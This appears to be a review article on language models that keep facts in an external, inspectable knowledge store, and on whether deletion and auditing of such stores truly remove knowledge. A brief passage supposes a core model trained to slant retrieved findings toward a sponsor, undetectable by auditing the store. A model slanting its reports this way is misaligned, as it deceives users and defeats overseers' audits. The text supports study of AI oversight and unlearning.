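# Auditing and Controlling What a Language Model Knows Through an Inspectable Knowledge Store

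## Keeping facts outside a model's weights, and the safety argument for it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Training sets the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers it uses in every computation. In most models, the weights hold grammar, habits of reasoning, and everything the model can state about the world. A smaller group of designs moves facts out of the weights and into a knowledge store, a collection of texts, facts or vectors that the model queries while it answers. The core model is the trained network that queries the store and turns the result into an answer. A lookup is one query together with the entries it returns.

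An external knowledge store is useful to developers because they can correct an entry without retraining the model, and because a small network with a good store can rival a much larger one on factual questions. The safety argument is that people can read and search a store, lock parts of it, and record who used what, none of which they can do comparably with weights. It is still unclear how large this difference is and how much oversight it would allow.

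### How a fact gets into the weights

Suppose someone asks a model with no store for Napoleon's birthplace, and it answers "Ajaccio". The network contains no record with Napoleon's name on it. It contains the residue of training. For each token x_t of the training text, the model assigned a probability given the tokens before it, and the training loss added up the penalties:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

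The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next. After each batch of text, an optimiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A sentence that gives Ajaccio as the birthplace contributes one small shift across the whole network, and billions of other tokens shift the same weights. With enough repetitions, "Ajaccio" becomes the most likely continuation.

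The same weights encode grammar and many unrelated facts, so developers can't simply remove the ones that store a person's birthplace. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, call this encoding entangled. They point out that a model must be trained on a fact many times before it recalls the fact reliably, and that developers then struggle to make it forget only that fact.

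*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) cites an estimate that models can hold about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 250 megabytes of facts, and there is no known procedure for listing them.

An auditor who wants to know what facts a model stores in its weights mostly has to question it. A correct answer is decent evidence that the model holds a fact, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because another wording may draw the fact out. The auditor also has to think of each question first, so questioning is poorly suited to finding knowledge nobody anticipated. Researchers have located and altered single facts inside trained networks, but they also had to start with a fact in mind.

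### Three ways to look up a birthplace

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program compares the question with the stored texts before the model runs, picks the passages that match best, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version. They split the stored texts into blocks of 1,024 tokens, scored each block against the text so far with BM25 (a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight), and put the highest-scoring block before that text. If x is the text so far and b is the chosen block, the model computes P(y | b, x) instead of P(y | x). For a question about Napoleon's birthplace, b might be a page from a biography, and the model would only have to copy "Ajaccio" from it.

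RAG leaves the network unchanged. This is a large part of its appeal, since it works even with a model that a developer can reach only through another company's interface. But the unchanged network also makes RAG weak for auditing. A large model very probably had Ajaccio in its weights already, so the answer could have come from the passage, the weights or both, and it would look the same in each case. Crespin and colleagues add that the model may ignore the retrieved evidence, blend it with memorised knowledge, or make claims that the source does not support.

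The nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM) brings the store in at the other end, where the model's prediction comes out. To build the store, a developer runs a network over a body of text and saves one entry for every token. The entry's value is the token. Its key is a vector representing the words that led up to it, which Min and colleagues take from the network's last layer. When the model then has to continue "Napoleon's birthplace is the town of", the program computes the vector for that phrase, finds the stored keys closest to it, and looks at which tokens followed them. Closer neighbours count for more. With d as the distance between two vectors and Enc as the network that produces them, the usual form is

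P_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(Enc(k), Enc(x))), summed over the neighbours whose value is y,

and the final prediction mixes this with the network's own:

P(y | x) = λ·P_LM(y | x) + (1−λ)·P_kNN(y | x)

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

As a made-up example, suppose the search returns three neighbours. Two are at distance 1 and were followed by "Ajaccio", and one is at distance 3 and was followed by "Corte". Their weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.05, so P_kNN gives "Ajaccio" about 0.94. If the network alone gave it 0.10 and λ is 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.05 + 0.47, or about 0.52. An auditor can see exactly how much probability each stored entry contributed, which RAG does not allow. But the 0.05 in that sum comes from the network, so it would remain even if every entry about Napoleon were removed. The lookup also repeats at every token, including tokens such as "the" that carry no fact.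 Zhao and colleagues object to these indiscriminate lookups, and the interesting ones would be hard to find in a log of them all.

Zhao and colleagues wanted a model that consults the store only when it needs a fact and does not learn the fact itself. They call the design a limited memory language model (LMLM), though the first version of their paper said "large memory". The design separates common knowledge from specific facts. Their example is a sentence giving Napoleon's date of birth, his birthplace in Corsica and his mother's name, Letizia Bonaparte. It is common knowledge that a person has a mother and is born at some place and time, and this can stay in the weights because it applies everywhere. The date, the town and the name are specific to Napoleon and help with nothing else, so they can go into a database.

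To prepare the training text, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark up a small set of passages, inserting a lookup wherever a specific fact about an entity appeared. They used these passages to train a smaller model, which then marked up a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens. This produced a store of 54.6 million triples, each made of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. In the marked-up corpus, a sentence about Napoleon's birthplace contains a query with his name and the relation, then the value the database would return, and then the word "Ajaccio".

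The core model then trains on the marked-up corpus with loss masking. The loss includes the ordinary text and the queries but leaves out the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup. Training therefore penalizes the model for omitting the query about the birthplace or writing it badly, but not for failing to predict what the database will return.

Only the returned value is excluded from the loss, though. The second "Ajaccio", in the running sentence, still counts like any other word. The model can easily copy it from the returned value a few tokens earlier, so also storing the fact in its weights would do little to reduce the loss, but the model could still store it. And where the annotating model failed to mark a fact, the core model trains on that fact in the ordinary way.

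In use, the LMLM writes text until it produces the marker that opens a lookup, then writes an entity and a relation. A program turns this query into a vector and searches for the most similar stored triple. If the similarity is at least 0.6, the program inserts the triple's value. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown". The matching has to be approximate because the same relation can appear under different names, such as "birthplace" and "place of birth". The store contains 9.5 million distinct entities and 8.5 million distinct relations. Approximate matching sometimes returns a fact about the wrong thing, although Zhao and colleagues note that someone who checks can see when this has happened.

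In a newer version, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the query is no longer readable. The model emits a single marker, and the network's internal state at that point, a vector of several hundred numbers, serves as the query. The values are still plain text, and each entry can be traced to a source document. Because entries no longer have to fit the triple format, the Wikipedia store grew to about 240 million entries, compared with about 145 million for a rebuilt version of the older design. A store that also covered general web text reached 2.2 billion. Factual accuracy improved as well, but the logs are harder to audit. A line that used to read "(Napoleon, birthplace), returned Ajaccio" now reads "a vector, returned Ajaccio", so an auditor has to infer what the query was about. The keys also come from the core model, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the index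 after fine-tuning.

### How completely the facts leave the weights

The three mechanisms describe how a model retrieves a fact from the store. A safety argument also depends on separation, the degree to which a fact in the store is absent from the weights. Existing designs fall into roughly four grades of separation.

| Separation | What keeps a stored fact out of the weights | How it can get in anyway |
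|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RAG) | Nothing | Any training text that states it |
| By instruction | Nothing; the prompt directs the model to the retrieved text | Any training text that states it |
| By loss masking (LMLM) | Training skips the value that a lookup returns | Mentions that the annotation missed; the copy in the running text |
| By data provenance (SILO) | Developers train the weights on other texts only | Permitted texts that state the same fact |

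A kNN-LM usually belongs in the top row, because its builders tend to fill the store with the same text that trained the network.

The RAG baseline that Zhao and colleagues built for comparison put four passages of about 100 words each into the input and instructed the model to answer "based on the given document". A stricter prompt could tell the model to disregard everything else it has learned. A model that complies will answer from the passages, but its weights are unchanged, so the old facts are still available if it doesn't comply or if a user gets it to ignore the instruction. Instruction ranks above ordinary RAG only because it may change how often the model relies on its weights.

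KARLA is intermediate between instruction and loss masking. Crespin and colleagues took Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already undergone ordinary pretraining, and fine-tuned them to query an existing knowledge base with the returned values masked. Masking at that stage reduces the pressure to memorise anything further, but it cannot remove what the models learned in pretraining. KARLA relies on that knowledge. In a tenth of the training queries, a failure signal replaced the result so that the model would learn to fall back on its weights when the knowledge base had no answer. This is sensible for a question-answering system, but someone who wants to withhold a fact would choose the opposite. The failure signal does at least show which statements had no entry to support them.

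SILO is blunter than masking because it keeps whole documents out of training. Min and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text in the public domain or under permissive licences, and put books, news and other restricted material only in the store. Because the models never trained on the stored documents, their weights contain nothing from them. This guarantee about documents is stronger than any that masking can offer, and it does not depend on an annotating model catching every mention.

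SILO's separation of text by provenance is a weaker guarantee about facts. Its permissive corpus included 2.9 billion tokens of old books from Project Gutenberg, and some of them very likely mention where Napoleon came from. SILO could therefore keep a modern biography only in its store and still have Ajaccio in its weights, whereas an LMLM would have masked Ajaccio wherever the annotation identified it. Min and colleagues measured something close to this, the overlap in word sequences between their permissive training text and evaluation texts from other domains. It averaged 17%, compared with 28% for a conventional training corpus. The order of the bottom two rows therefore depends on the fact. Provenance works better for a laboratory protocol that exists in one restricted document, but masking may work better for anything that many texts repeat.

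Another approach edits the training text instead of selecting it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. The model can learn that people have birthplaces, but not where a particular person was born. When the model is used, a program also replaces the names in the question and supporting text with placeholders, then restores the names in the answer.

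The stronger separation has been shown only in small models. The LMLMs that Zhao and colleagues pretrained from scratch had at most 382 million parameters, and those of Feldman and colleagues had at most 360 million. Feldman and colleagues call their experiments modest in model and data scale. The systems that people most want to audit are far larger, and their developers would have to decide on masking or provenance before pretraining, since neither can be added afterward.

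### Where the safety argument came from

The parts of the safety argument come from people with different aims. Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, a two-page prospectus from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that competent machines should be fully literate, able to read from a shared body of knowledge and write things worth keeping in it. He proposed storing this knowledge as graphs whose nodes are vectors, which he considered more expressive than natural language and easier for machines to compute with. Systems built around such a store might be more interpretable than today's opaque models and might complement or replace them.

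He also thought this could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. If the store represents separate things separately and joins them by distinct relations, people have a better chance of understanding it than a mass of undifferentiated weights. Even in the worst plausible case, he thought, a reader who couldn't follow an entry's content could still tell what it was about. The other benefit is corrigibility, meaning that people can correct a system after building it. Changing what a system believes would resemble editing a list of statements. If many AI agents shared one store, people could revise the knowledge of all of them at once, without going through each agent's own training and rewards.

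Drexler presented this as a possibility, without experiments, and a reader objected that whatever people find hard to understand would collect in the parts that nobody had constrained. Drexler's proposal also assumes that people could read a store of vectors. Feldman and colleagues are more critical of vector memories, noting that learned memory layers improve accuracy but that people cannot directly inspect or edit their contents. Moving knowledge out of the main network makes it auditable only if it is stored in a form that people can read. The later work uses triples and text spans, which are plainer than Drexler's graphs and better suited to the argument.

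Min and colleagues turned to a store because of legal risk. By 2023, authors and other rights holders had filed a series of lawsuits over the use of their work in training. In the United States, the outcome depends partly on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work based on factors such as commercial purpose and the amount taken. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights to access, correct and erase their personal data, and retraining a model for every erasure would be prohibitively expensive. Min and colleagues concluded that developers should be conservative about what they train into the weights, because it is hard to trace or remove later, and should put risky text in the store, where they can do both. If an owner opts out, the developer can delete the document from the store, and it no longer contributes to any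 prediction. The researchers said the design lowers legal risk but does not eliminate it. In their tests, the store also closed about 90% of the performance gap between their model and a comparable one trained mostly on risky text.

Most of this reasoning also applies to misuse, with a safety reviewer in place of the copyright owner and dual-use knowledge in place of the restricted novel. Dual-use knowledge includes the parts of virology that serve medicine but could also help someone cause serious harm. Copyright protects a particular text, so SILO solved the publisher's problem by keeping that text out of the weights. But a reviewer who wants to keep a dangerous method from the public gains nothing if the model learned the same method from a different paper that was legal to use.

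*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a 2025 position paper from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, proposes attribution-based control. Data owners would keep fine-grained, enforceable control over how training and inference use their data, and users would choose which sources to draw on. At present, an owner must either hand over a copy and support every prediction the model will ever make, or refuse and support none. With attribution-based control, a hospital could let its records inform one kind of answer and withhold them from another. The paper also mentions dual-use biological datasets as material that needs strict access control.

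OpenMined argues that weights obscure their sources because training adds contributions together, and a sum does not reveal its parts. For example, 7 could be 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. The number of routes by which one training example might have influenced one output grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so nobody can trace them all by brute force. Keeping 1 and 6 side by side, which OpenMined calls concatenation, would preserve the sources. The candidates for this treatment are facts that come from few sources, such as a company's manufacturing process. English grammar and the principles of arithmetic don't need it, because they belong to everyone and appear in nearly every document.

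The arithmetic is only an analogy, but it shows why a developer with only the final weights cannot recover who contributed what. The constructive half of the paper has less support. It assumes that privacy filters can separate common information from source-specific information inside a network, that the source-specific part will divide by owner, and that parts from different owners will recombine efficiently. OpenMined says all three assumptions still need empirical validation, although the paper's title refers to existing techniques. One of the proposed filters, differential privacy, limits how much any single training example can affect the result. In an experiment the paper cites, differential privacy cut accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from 98.3% to 90%.

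Feldman and colleagues draw the most explicit link between externalised knowledge and safety auditing. They expect externalised knowledge to help with unlearning (making a trained model lose specified knowledge without retraining it from scratch). They also expect it to help with monitoring, auditing and transparency in general "if the pathways for using knowledge remain legible".

### The argument in steps

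Put in order, these pieces make an argument with six premises.

1. The store holds the knowledge in question exclusively. The weights do not contain it.
2. The operator can record every use of the store: the query, the entries it returned, and when.
3. People can trace an output to the stored entries that it came from.
4. The operator can restrict access, so that some users or some tasks never receive certain entries.
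5. Reviewers can read the contents and find what should not be there.
6. Weights allow none of this to the same degree.

If all six hold, people can audit what the system knows. The safety conclusion also requires the inference that people who can audit the system's knowledge can oversee the system.

The safety argument depends far more on Premise 1 than on the premises around it. Suppose the premise fails for Napoleon's birthplace, and the weights hold Ajaccio too. The model can then answer without a lookup, leaving no record in the log. If it does look the fact up, the returned entry matches the answer but may not have caused it. An operator who withholds the entry still leaves a copy in the weights, and a reviewer who reads the whole store sees only part of what the model can say. Similarly, deleting an entry removes the fact only if it isn't stored anywhere else.

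Partial exclusivity is enough for some purposes, however. An operator concerned about a narrow body of dual-use knowledge needs to keep that knowledge out of the weights, but can accept a core model that still contains facts such as capitals and birthdays. This is much easier to achieve than keeping all facts out. It does require someone to decide before training which facts to exclude, when nobody may know which ones will matter.

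Recording lookups and tracing outputs to stored entries are separate premises. Software can log lookups whatever the core model does with the results, so premise 2 is mostly a matter of engineering, provided the model performs a lookup when it should. It does not always do so. For example, Feldman and colleagues raised scores by up to 9.3 points simply by forcing a lookup before the answer. Premise 3 requires faithful attribution, which means identifying the stored entries that caused an output, not just entries that agree with it. The inserted value in an LMLM comes close to meeting this requirement, because a program copied it word for word from the store. The rest of the sentence has no such direct link to a stored entry. In the long passages that Crespin and colleagues used for evaluation, the knowledge base supplied 22% of the tokens in one domain and 13% in another, and the core model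 had to produce everything else, including whatever connects one fact to the next.

Premise 4 requires that the system can identify who is asking and for what purpose. Premise 5 is true of any single entry in a store of triples or text, but being able to read 2.2 billion entries doesn't mean anyone has read them, and a reader may not recognise a dangerous entry on sight. Both premises also assume that sensitive information is contained in a single entry, where access controls can block it or a reviewer can find it, rather than emerging from a combination of harmless entries.

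The sixth premise is a comparison, so it can become false even if stores do not change. Their advantage shrinks if developers learn to confine particular knowledge to particular weights and switch those weights off for some users. Feldman and colleagues mention an existing method that isolates memorised material in designated parameters, but criticise it for keeping the knowledge inside the model. That criticism is fair if the aim is to read the knowledge, but weaker if the aim is only to withhold it.

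The final inference, from what the store contains to what the system will do, needs the most support, but arguments that rely on reading the database tend to pass over it. What a system does depends on its skills and aims as well as its facts, and by design the store holds only the facts. Two systems could have identical stores even if one developer trained its core model to report what it finds and another trained its model to slant what it finds in favour of a sponsor. An audit of the stores would give the same result for both.

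Each step can fail even if the others hold, so each needs its own test. Premise 1 is the natural place to start. It can be tested by deleting an entry, switching off the lookups, and asking the model for the deleted fact.

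## Deleting a fact, and testing whether it is gone

Removing Napoleon's birthplace from a system could mean three things, and an operator can achieve one without the others. Deleting the entry takes (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio out of the store. Removing the fact from the weights means that the core model can no longer produce "Ajaccio" from its own parameters. Making the answer unobtainable is the strictest of the three, because the system must not produce "Ajaccio" in response to any question, however worded, whether the answer comes from the weights, another entry or a lucky guess.

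An operator can confirm that an entry is gone by searching the store. Questioning the core model with lookups off gives weaker evidence about whether the weights still contain the fact. Nobody can fully test whether an answer is unobtainable, because that would require trying every question a user might think of. The experiments so far show that deleting entries is easy, but they provide mixed evidence about whether deleted facts remain in the weights and little evidence about whether determined users can still obtain them.

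### Taking Harry Potter out of the store

SILO is a good place to start because its developers know exactly which documents its weights never saw. Min and colleagues evaluated it with perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the training loss averaged over the tokens, and lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

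Without a store, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 19.0 across eight kinds of text that its permissive training data covered poorly or not at all. With a kNN-LM store, the average fell to 12.0. Pythia, an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model trained mostly on restricted text, scored 11.3. The store therefore closed 91% of the gap with Pythia (7.0 of 7.7 points). RAG, which places retrieved blocks in the input, closed only 27%.

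Results varied widely around the average. On clinical notes, the store cut perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6, well below Pythia's 13.1. On a collection of mostly copyrighted books, it cut perplexity only from 19.3 to 17.4, still above Pythia's 12.6. The setup was also favourable, because Min and colleagues gave each kind of text its own store, filled with more text of the same kind.

If the store supplies that much of the performance, removing text from it should reduce performance. Min and colleagues tested this with the Harry Potter novels, measuring perplexity on one book at a time. Perplexity averaged 12.9 with the other books of the series in the store, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with no store. The full store therefore lowered perplexity by 4.5 points, and removing the other Harry Potter books eliminated 3.6 points of that improvement. The remaining 0.9 presumably came from unrelated books,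 which help a little with any novel.

This is good evidence that an opt-out has an effect, and that the weights held no copy of the series that could make up for the loss. But perplexity on a novel mostly measures how well a model predicts its prose. A model can predict a page of Harry Potter badly and still answer correctly when asked who Hermione is, and the experiment did not include questions of that kind. SILO's permissive training text contained 5.9 billion tokens of conversation from Hacker News and Ubuntu chat rooms, where people very likely mention the books, so the weights may still hold some facts about the novels after the opt-out removes them.

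### Taking ten invented authors out of the store

Zhao and colleagues tested deleting facts on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors were invented for the benchmark, a model's pretraining data cannot have included facts about them, and researchers control every mention of them. The task was to delete the facts about ten authors, which make up 5% of the data.

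TOFU compares the resulting model with a "retain model" that never trained on those ten invented authors. A statistical test checks whether the two models behave differently on the forgotten questions, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. A separate score, model utility, combines measures of how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

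For this experiment Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, rather than the small LMLMs they had pretrained from scratch. They trained it on annotated Wikipedia text to make lookups, then fine-tuned it on the invented authors with the returned values masked. Deleting the ten authors' entries was enough to pass the test, without reducing utility or changing any weights. The researchers also tracked the training loss on the masked values. It dropped quickly in ordinary fine-tuning, as it would if the model were memorising them, but stayed high with masking.

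The alternative is to make the model unlearn the fact by changing its weights. Zhao and colleagues compared their deletion with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which fine-tunes a model away from the answers it should forget. NPO was the strongest such method they considered, but it reduced the model's utility and damaged its knowledge of authors it was supposed to remember. Other training-based methods either failed to make the model forget or ruined it.

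Feldman and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026. They added the invented authors to the Wikipedia store of a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM, fine-tuned the model, and deleted the forget set's entries. They ran NPO on an ordinary model of the same size, using five random seeds. Deletion again passed the forgetting test without a loss of utility, and NPO again damaged related knowledge. The wider literature is consistent with these results. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) cite work up to a 2026 review by Lizzo and Heck as evidence that traces of training data are hard to remove from weights.

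It is less clear how well the TOFU results apply to real facts. Researchers using the benchmark know every place where a fact occurs, and they delete everything about an author at once, so no stray entry or unmarked sentence remains to reveal the answer. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't show that none exists. Both comparisons with NPO also come from developers of the store-based design, and Zhao and colleagues caution that the likelihood-based scores are not directly comparable across methods.

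The two approaches also solve different problems. NPO works on a model that already holds the fact in its weights, whereas deletion from an LMLM relies on the fact never having entered them. If it did, the operator needs something like NPO to remove it.

Feldman and colleagues roughly estimated how often their annotation misses a fact. They used Claude Opus 5 to check the annotation of about the first 500 tokens of 25 Wikipedia articles against their guidelines. The annotating models had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If a corpus stated a fact 1,000 times and the misses were independent, about 26 of those statements would enter the training loss unmasked. A fact stated twice would probably not enter at all. Most private details are rare, so they are less likely than well-known facts to enter the loss unmasked.

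### Switching off the store

Zhao and colleagues also ran two tests on the LMLMs they had pretrained on Wikipedia, with the database completely disabled. In FactScore, the model writes short biographies, a grader splits them into individual claims, and the score is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the expected answer is "actor". Feldman and colleagues repeated both tests on Co-LMLM and added others, including trivia questions from TriviaQA.

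| Model and test | Store on | Store off | Ordinary model of the same size and training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM 382M, FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| LMLM 382M, T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| Co-LMLM 360M, FactScore | 34.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| Co-LMLM 360M, T-REx | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| Co-LMLM 360M with web text, T-REx | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| Co-LMLM 360M with web text, TriviaQA | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 |

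The drop between the first two columns of scores shows that the system depends on its store. Both teams emphasise this drop and treat it as evidence that knowledge has moved out of the weights, but an ordinary model with RAG also does much worse without its documents. In tests by Feldman and colleagues, an ordinary 360-million-parameter model scored 86.4 on T-REx with retrieved passages and 50.5 without them. That 36-point fall is larger than any in the table, even though the model's training kept nothing out of the weights.

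Comparing the last two columns is a test of separation. If masking works, a model with its store off should recall fewer facts than an ordinary model trained on the same text. On FactScore, the LMLM was only 1.2 points worse. At two of Zhao and colleagues' four model sizes, it scored higher with the database off than the ordinary model did (14.9 against 10.7 at 124 million parameters, and 11.3 against 10.1 at 176 million). Co-LMLM scored 18.7 against 10.0. Masking presumably did not put extra facts into the weights. FactScore measures the accuracy of whatever claims a model makes, so a model that makes only safe, general claims could score higher than one that makes up dates. Ordinary models this small are also poor at biographies, which leaves little room for a masked model to do worse. FactScore therefore provides very little evidence about separation.

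T-REx is more informative. With the database off, the LMLM scored 13.5 points lower than the ordinary model, so masking did keep some knowledge out of the model. But it still reached 74% of the ordinary model's score. The Co-LMLM trained on Wikipedia reached 59%, which suggests that the newer method is somewhat better at separating knowledge from the model. On TriviaQA, the Co-LMLM trained on web text reached about half of the ordinary model's score.

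Some of what remains may be guesswork rather than memory. Someone who has never heard of Jaideep Sahni could guess "actor", and might well be right. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the ordinary model scored 15.2 at 135 million parameters and Co-LMLM with its store off scored 15.4 at the same size. A model this small is unlikely to have memorised much about subjects whose pages get fewer than 100 views a month, so much of that 15% is probably guesswork. Neither team measured what a model with good English and no specific facts would score on T-REx, so we can't tell how much of the 38.5 is memory and how much is guessing. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

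### Asking for one deleted fact at a time

Average scores cannot show whether a particular fact survived its deletion, or where it survived. Raeesi and Roed designed an audit to find out. They took the released 382-million-parameter LMLM, the same size that scored 38.5 on T-REx, and put each question to it under three conditions:

- FULL: the fact is in the store and lookups are on.
- DEL-ON: they have deleted the fact, and lookups are still on.
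- DEL-OFF: they have deleted the fact and switched lookups off.

Let o be the correct answer for a fact f, and Y(f, c) the model's answer under condition c. Each fact then gets two scores, which are 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o

The average of L is the parametric leakage, the share of deleted facts that the model still answers correctly with lookups off. The average of R is the share that it answers correctly only by using what remains in the store. A test like TOFU's gives one p-value for the whole deletion, so it cannot distinguish between these two shares.

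Raeesi and Roed used the released LMLM database to build twelve small ones, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. Base has one plain triple per fact. Alias stores the fact under alternative names. Noise adds differently worded entries that lead to the same answer, and Collision adds entries about the same subject that lead to different answers. To delete a fact, they removed its triple and every triple that matched it under their list of aliases, then checked that none was left. They asked for each fact in six ways, such as a direct question, a sentence with a blank, and a passage for the model to continue.

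This gave 12,228 deletions and 14 correct answers with lookups off, a parametric leakage of 0.11%. The effective sample is smaller, because the deletions cover 2,038 target facts with six wordings each, and some facts, such as the capital of the United States, recur in several databases. Still, 14 is very few, and Raeesi and Roed conclude that the model behaves much as if it had never seen the facts.

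### Why 0.11% and 38.5% can both be right

Without its database, a model completes 38.5% of T-REx statements, but the audit finds that a model recalls about one deleted fact in a thousand. The tests differ in several ways, most of which make the audit's figure smaller.

Scoring is one of them. T-REx counts an output as correct if the right word is among its first five content words, while the audit requires the whole answer, after tidying, to equal the expected one. If the expected answer is "Paris" and the model writes "the city of Paris in northern France", the output passes on T-REx but fails in the audit.

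The audit's more detailed results suggest that this happened. In the Base version of the countries database, with passages to continue and lookups off, the model got none of 100 facts exactly right. But on average its output contained 18% of the words in the correct answer, and only 4% of the words it wrote were in that answer. Long outputs that include the right name would produce this pattern, though some of the matches may be common words. Passages to continue are also the wording closest to T-REx. In most other combinations of database and wording, the overlap was below 10%, and for facts from the released database it was between about 1% and 5%. Looser scoring would therefore raise the leakage figure, but probably to far below 38.5%.

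Guessing probably explains much of the rest of the gap. A T-REx statement gives the model a context and often a small set of plausible answers, whereas many of the audit's prompts give only a name and a relation. Guessing affects the audit too. Raeesi and Roed illustrate parametric leakage with the fact that Michael Jordan's sport is basketball, which a model could also get right by guessing a popular sport.

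The model's accuracy in the audit was also low even with the store intact, at about 33% to 46% depending on the version of the database. In three of the thirteen databases it was close to zero, so deleting their entries could hardly lower it further. But low accuracy doesn't explain the low leakage, because the model answered roughly 4,500 prompts correctly under FULL, and even if all 14 leaks came from those, the rate would be about 0.3%.

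The text the model receives when lookups are off may also matter. In the Michael Jordan illustration, the lookup returns the word "unknown" before the model answers. Zhao and colleagues note that they never trained the model to handle that word. The model may be less likely to name a town right after "unknown" than when it is writing ordinary prose.

The audit's biggest weakness is that it has no ordinary model for comparison. Zhao and colleagues could compare 38.5 with 52.0, but nobody has tested an ordinary 382-million-parameter model on Raeesi and Roed's prompts with their strict scoring, and it might do badly too. If it scored 20%, then 0.11% would be excellent evidence of separation, but if it scored 1%, the result would mostly reflect the difficulty of the test.

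Most plausibly, the LMLM rarely produces a specific deleted fact from its weights when asked, but the weights contain enough general knowledge to complete many easy statements. That would be a good outcome if the deleted fact were someone's date of birth. It is less reassuring for dual-use knowledge, where a partial answer could help and the person asking may be persistent. Raeesi and Roed always used the model's single most likely output, but a user could sample a hundred answers and check each one. The audit doesn't show how often the deleted fact would be among them.

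### How neighbouring entries rebuild an answer

Far more answers remained available through the store. With lookups on, the model still answered correctly after deletion in 0.7% of cases with the released database, 3.7% with Base, 6.2% with Alias, 7.2% with Collision and 13.6% with Noise.

Raeesi and Roed illustrate this with the capital of the United States. The Noise version of the countries database contains two relevant entries:

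(United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C.

(Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C.

They delete the first triple but not the second, because their procedure removes a triple only if its subject, relation and answer all match, and "Government of United States" is not an alias of "United States". When the model looks up the capital again, the program finds no exact match and returns the closest remaining entry, which is the seat of government. The deletion worked as specified, but the model still answers "Washington, D.C.", which it takes from that entry and not from its weights.

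In the Collision version, the nearest remaining entry is (United States, Largest City) → New York City, so the model outputs New York City as the capital. An operator who only wanted the system to stop answering has instead made it give a false answer, which someone auditing for leaks would count as a success.

One of the audit's settings contributes to both outcomes. An LMLM normally receives "unknown" when no entry is similar enough, but Raeesi and Roed had the program return the best remaining match regardless. With the original rule, some of the surviving answers and some of the false ones would probably disappear. Raeesi and Roed leave tests of other thresholds to future work.

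The 13.6% is also an average over very different databases. For countries, the model recovered between 23% and 46% of the deleted answers, depending on the wording. It recovered about 4% for sports and none for politicians, but it had answered almost no questions about politicians even with the store intact. Leaving out the politicians raises the average for Noise to about 20%. These databases were built to make deletion fail, so the figures show how severe the problem can be but don't measure how often it occurs.

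The 0.7% for the released database looks more representative, but it is only four answers out of 600, from 100 facts. Raeesi and Roed list an audit of the full 54.6-million-triple store as future work. Facts extracted from an encyclopedia often recur in lists, biographies and articles on related subjects, so the full store might behave more like Noise than the small sample suggests.

Raeesi and Roed also report that, when an answer survived, the entries the program had retrieved almost never included one equivalent to the deleted fact. This follows from the method, because if the deletion removed every equivalent entry, the program had none to retrieve. They prove this, and treat the agreement between the proof and the observed result as a check that their deletion was complete.

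They suggest two remedies. One is to delete everything within a certain similarity of the target. A wide enough radius would include the seat of government, but it might also include the largest city, which the operator wants to keep. The other is to store each fact once and make every paraphrase a pointer to that record, so that a single deletion removes them all. Someone or some program then has to recognise, when facts are entered, that "capital" and "seat of government" mean the same thing for the United States but not for the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague.

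Neither remedy addresses a model's ability to infer a deleted fact from the remaining entries. The audit covers single facts in English, not questions that combine several entries. A store might no longer contain Napoleon's birthplace but still have his baptism record, his parents' address and a list of famous natives of Ajaccio, from which a capable core model could infer it. The 382-million-parameter model in the audit probably couldn't, so a larger one might recover more from the same store.

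### Deleting from a store of billions

Co-LMLM extends the evidence to much larger stores, with up to 2.2 billion entries, but its models are no larger than the LMLM that Raeesi and Roed audited. Feldman and colleagues repeated the TOFU test and the tests with the store off. They did not delete real facts one by one and check whether any survived, so there is no equivalent of the 0.11% or 13.6% figures for stores this large.

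The TOFU result also avoids what is likely to be the main difficulty with a large store, which is that other entries may paraphrase a deleted fact. Wikipedia contains nothing about the invented authors, so once their entries were deleted, the remaining 240 million contained no paraphrases of those facts. For real people there would be many. Feldman and colleagues add an entry to the index everywhere the annotation marks a fact, so a birthplace that appears in 300 passages can have 300 entries.

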